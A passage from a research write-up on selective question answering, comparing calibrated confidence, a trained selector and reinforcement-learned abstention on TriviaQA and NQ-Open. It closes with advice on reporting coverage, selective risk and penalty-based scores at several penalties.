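Calibration turned a loss into a gain without changing the ranking, because each confidence threshold then corresponded to the intended probability of being correct. Refitting the original confidence with more labels did not improve the results further. The selector improved the ranking, so it released more answers with fewer errors. Its advantage over the calibrated original was 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026).

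At a threshold of 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of questions, but the selector had a selective risk of 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the calibrated original. At 0.85, the calibrated original answered only two of 2,000 questions, because it was calibrated well enough that its confidence almost never reached the threshold. The selector answered 20.9%, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong. Testing at only one threshold would have missed either the difference in risk at similar coverage or the difference in coverage.

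The experiments also included four versions of reinforcement learning in which the model itself chose between answering and abstaining. The best had a mean score of 0.009, and the differences between versions varied too much from run to run to be conclusive. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 cut coverage by only about two percentage points. The 12 training runs took almost 24 hours in total, compared with under two hours for the three selector runs. The comparison is uneven because the selector used 2,000 training questions and reinforcement learning used 504.

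#### The same selector on new questions

The results were worse on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The researchers kept the selector and its calibration from TriviaQA. The selector still ranked answers much better than the original confidence did (AUROC 0.787 against 0.648) and had a better Brier score (0.172 against 0.237). But its mean score was −0.012, so always abstaining would have been better. Only 66% of the answers it released at a threshold of 0.85 were correct, so the threshold wasn't safe on unfamiliar questions.

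Part of the loss may come from the grading. The automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a list of reference answers. One annotator reviewed 150 responses, with suggested labels from ChatGPT, and judged 40 of the 62 that the grader had marked wrong to be correct. The sample wasn't random, so these numbers don't give the grader's overall error rate. Correcting these grades barely changed the TriviaQA result, but it raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.006), so the selector may roughly break even there.

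### What to report

A useful report starts with accuracy when errors carry no penalty and the examiner instructs the model to guess. This measures how often the model can answer correctly, without penalizing caution. The examiner then repeats the test with several announced penalties for errors, such as 1, 4 and 9, and reports coverage, selective risk and the score at each. A negative score means the model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

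If a test reports scores at only one penalty, the examiner's choice of penalty can decide which model scores higher, as it does for Carbon and Fable 5.1. The ranking of the original and squared confidences in the ten-case example also reverses between λ = 4 and λ = 9. A table of scores at several penalties lets readers use the column that matches how serious a wrong answer is for them.

In a separate run, the model should give its best guess and a confidence for every question, including those it would otherwise decline. The examiner can score the confidences with the Brier score or log loss. If they cover only the questions the model chose to answer, it can look better calibrated by declining more. In the ten-case example, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.175 over all ten cases but only 0.05 over the first three. The examiner should report accuracy alongside the proper score,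 because the proper score also rewards wrong answers given with a confidence near 0.

ECE can't replace these figures. In the ten-case example, the constant confidence of 0.60 has a perfect ECE but scores 0 at λ = 9, where the overconfident original scores 3 points. If the second run gives a good risk–coverage curve but the model scores badly at the announced penalties, the model isn't using all the information in its confidence when it decides whether to answer. Applying a threshold to that confidence outside the model could then improve the score without further training.

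Tests with high penalties also need more questions to measure a score precisely. For a model that answers like Fable 5.1, the standard error on 6,000 questions is about 1 point per 100 questions at λ = 1 and about 5 at λ = 9. Grading mistakes matter more at high penalties too, since marking a correct answer as wrong lowers the score by 10 points at λ = 9, compared with 2 at λ = 1. A hand check of a random sample of the answers marked wrong, published beside the scores, would show how much of the penalty came from the model's own mistakes.
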